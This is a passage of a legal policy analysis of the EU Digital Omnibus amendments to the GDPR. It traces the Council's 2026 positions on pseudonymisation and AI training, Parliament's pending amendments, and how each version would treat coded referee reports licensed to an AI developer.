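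The February draft also removed the definition of scientific research. Its preamble says instead that a project should qualify because of its objective characteristics and not only because the company calls it research. The draft also made access requests harder to refuse than the Commission had wanted, because a company would have to show that the person had an "abusive intention". An author who asks for her data because she is considering a copyright claim does not obviously have such an intention. But the draft still treated an offer to withdraw a request in return for a benefit as a sign of abuse.

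EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed these deletions. Supporters of the reform were disappointed. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv), called the new direction entirely wrong. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complained that the Council's version "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and gives more power to regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. This accurately describes the first draft's treatment of pseudonymisation, which relied on a recital and on EDPB guidelines. The objection is less convincing, though, because the EDPB's latest draft guidelines already accept that data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another.

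In April, the governments also rejected Article 88c, the article on AI. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* describes their second compromise, dated 15 April, as explicitly opposing it. By October, however, a similar provision was back in the text as Article 88bis.

A new article on pseudonymisation would put parts of Recitals 26 and 28 into the binding text, according to an explanatory note from the Council of the EU. In June the presidency added a paragraph about passing pseudonymised data to someone who can identify the people it describes. The Commission's definition had departed from the case law on this point.

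Ambassadors discussed a compromise on 7 October without adopting it, then agreed on a revised text on 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the revised text. Germany's known objections concerned cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, not the definition of personal data. That may be why noyb still counts Germany among the supporters of the AI provision.

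### The Council's position of October 2026

The wording of Article 4(1) stays the same. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that part of the Commission's idea returns in a new Article 25a. Under this article, pseudonymised data is not personal data for a third party that cannot identify the person behind it. If the third party passes the data to someone who can, it is processing personal data again. A company that handles the data on someone else's behalf is always subject to the GDPR. The EDPB would explain what pseudonymisation and anonymisation require in practice.

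Reports that the Council kept the definition are therefore correct but could be misleading. Rijo describes the result as a "relative definition", and it would work that way for anyone buying coded data. The Council's text follows EDPS v SRB more closely than the Commission's does. It also settles a point the Court left open. A firm that cleans referee reports on a publisher's instructions could not escape the GDPR by saying it doesn't know who the referees are.

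Commentators disagree about what Article 88bis would do. noyb says that processing personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful, and that AI companies' commercial interests would generally prevail over people's rights. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls this a "digital expropriation of Europeans". Cornelißen reads the article as confirming that AI companies may rely on legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f), which still requires the usual balancing test. Rudl also reports that Article 6 remains the legal basis, though he considers it a shaky one.

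Cornelißen's reading is more plausible, since a provision that refers to Article 6(1)(f) would normally make that article's conditions apply. But noyb makes a good point about the safeguards. The Council requires AI companies to respect the right to object under Article 21 and to take suitable technical and organisational measures, both of which the GDPR already requires. There would be little reason to adopt the proposed article if it changed nothing, so a judge in a case like the one in Cologne might well take it as a sign that legislators expect AI training to pass the balancing test in most cases.

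noyb also argues that the main beneficiaries would be large American companies, which hold far more European data than European companies do and have more money to exploit it. That matters for a bill whose stated aim is to make Europe more competitive. Some criticism of the Commission's original AI provisions has come from lawyers who advise companies. White cites an article by Lokke Moerel of the law firm Morrison & Foerster, who argued that they "miss the mark and create more issues than they simplify".

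Cornelißen says that companies would find it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests, but that the Council's announcement does not make clear how much easier. In November, netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus* reported on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights.

### Where Parliament stands

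Negotiations between the Council and Parliament can begin only when Parliament has its own position, and it had none by early December 2026. Rudl and Cornelißen expect one in February 2027. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reports that members paused their talks after a split within the European People's Party (EPP), the largest group. If the pause is long, Parliament may not have a position by February.

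Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the parts of the proposal on the GDPR and cookies. According to Rijo, noyb examined them for its *Ranking* (2026) and judged that 248 of the EPP's amendments would weaken privacy. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, which scores each group's amendments, gives the Greens 17 points for strengthening privacy, and the Social Democrats and the Left 12 each. These scores reflect a campaign group's idea of good privacy law, but they suggest that Parliament could favour either stronger or weaker privacy protection than the Council.

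In March 2026 the EU's heads of state and government called for agreement on all such simplification bills before the end of the year, but this one will miss that deadline. Ireland, which holds the Council presidency, was due to lead the negotiations, but its term ends on 31 December, so Lithuania will probably lead them instead.

### One set of coded reports under three texts

The table compares how the versions apply to the publisher's 40,000 coded referee reports, some of which the hydrologist wrote. It assumes that the AI developer that licenses the reports cannot get the list of names or identify any referees in other ways.

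| | Current law | Commission's text | Council's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data for the publisher? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Personal data for the developer? | No | No | No |
| If the developer only works on the publisher's instructions? | Yes, according to the EDPB | Open to argument | Yes |
| If the developer passes the reports to someone who can recognise referees? | Personal data for the transfer and the recipient | Personal data for the recipient only | Personal data for the transfer and the recipient |
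| Who says what good coding requires? | Regulators and courts | The Commission, in binding rules | The EDPB, in guidance |
| Does a referee need a reason to object to AI training? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does a referee have a right to credit? | No | No | No |

Under all three texts, the developer can train a model on the reports without applying the GDPR. The Commission's version would also let it rely on official criteria to show that the coding was good enough, and would reduce its risk if it later released the reports as a dataset. The Council's text would mainly give it certainty, because it could cite an article of the GDPR instead of a judgment, as it has to now.

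Very little would change for the publisher. It would still need a legal ground for licensing the reports and have to tell the referees about the developer. The Commission's proposals on research could weaken the duty to inform, but only if the publisher could show that the licence served scientific research. Selling reports to improve a commercial chatbot would be unlikely to qualify, though the Commission's definition of scientific research is loose enough for a publisher to argue that it does.

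The hydrologist would still have to take her objection to the publisher rather than the developer. Under the Commission's text, she could tell the publisher to leave her reports out without giving a reason, if licensing reports for training counts as processing personal data to develop AI. Under the current law and the Council's text, she would have to give a reason, and the publisher might still be able to override her objection.

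She would first have to learn about the deal. If the publisher has not told her, she can make an access request, but this is where the Commission's text protects her least. The publisher might refuse because she wants a share of the licence fee, which is not a data protection purpose. The February draft would have required the publisher to prove an abusive intention, which is much harder to show when someone only asks where her reports went.

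### Credit for an idea under the new texts

The Commission's additions and the Council's new article deal only with whether someone can identify the person. Neither institution has proposed changing the words "relating to". If another engineer restated the hydrologist's method without naming her, the restatement would therefore remain outside the GDPR.

Both texts also leave the developer with a reason not to learn who the referees are. The Council's text would make the legal effect of this choice more predictable, since a company could tell from the GDPR itself that the law does not apply if it stays ignorant of their identities. Neither text would require the publisher to make credit or payment a condition of the licence.

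The proposals on research contain one indirect route to credit. The Commission would require research to follow the ethical standards of its field. The preamble to its proposal lists reliability, honesty, respect and accountability, the four principles of the European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity, which treats using someone's ideas without credit as plagiarism. The Council's February draft also mentioned rules for research integrity. If a developer claimed that training a model was scientific research, a regulator could ask whether the project gave credit as researchers in the field would expect.

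This would be a condition of the developer's privileges, not a right the hydrologist could enforce. It would also be hard to apply to a model trained on millions of texts. Most companies could avoid the condition by relying on legitimate interests instead of claiming to do research.

The bill protects know-how only in its provisions on trade secrets. The EU's Data Act requires companies that hold data from connected products, such as a network of river sensors, to share it with users. The Omnibus would give those companies another ground for refusing to disclose trade secrets, if they can show a high risk that the secrets will reach businesses in countries with weaker protection. Germany pressed for stronger safeguards, and the governments added some before agreeing on the text in October. If an engineering firm built the hydrologist's method into its sensors and kept it secret, the firm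 could use this rule to withhold it. She would have no say unless she controlled the secret herself.
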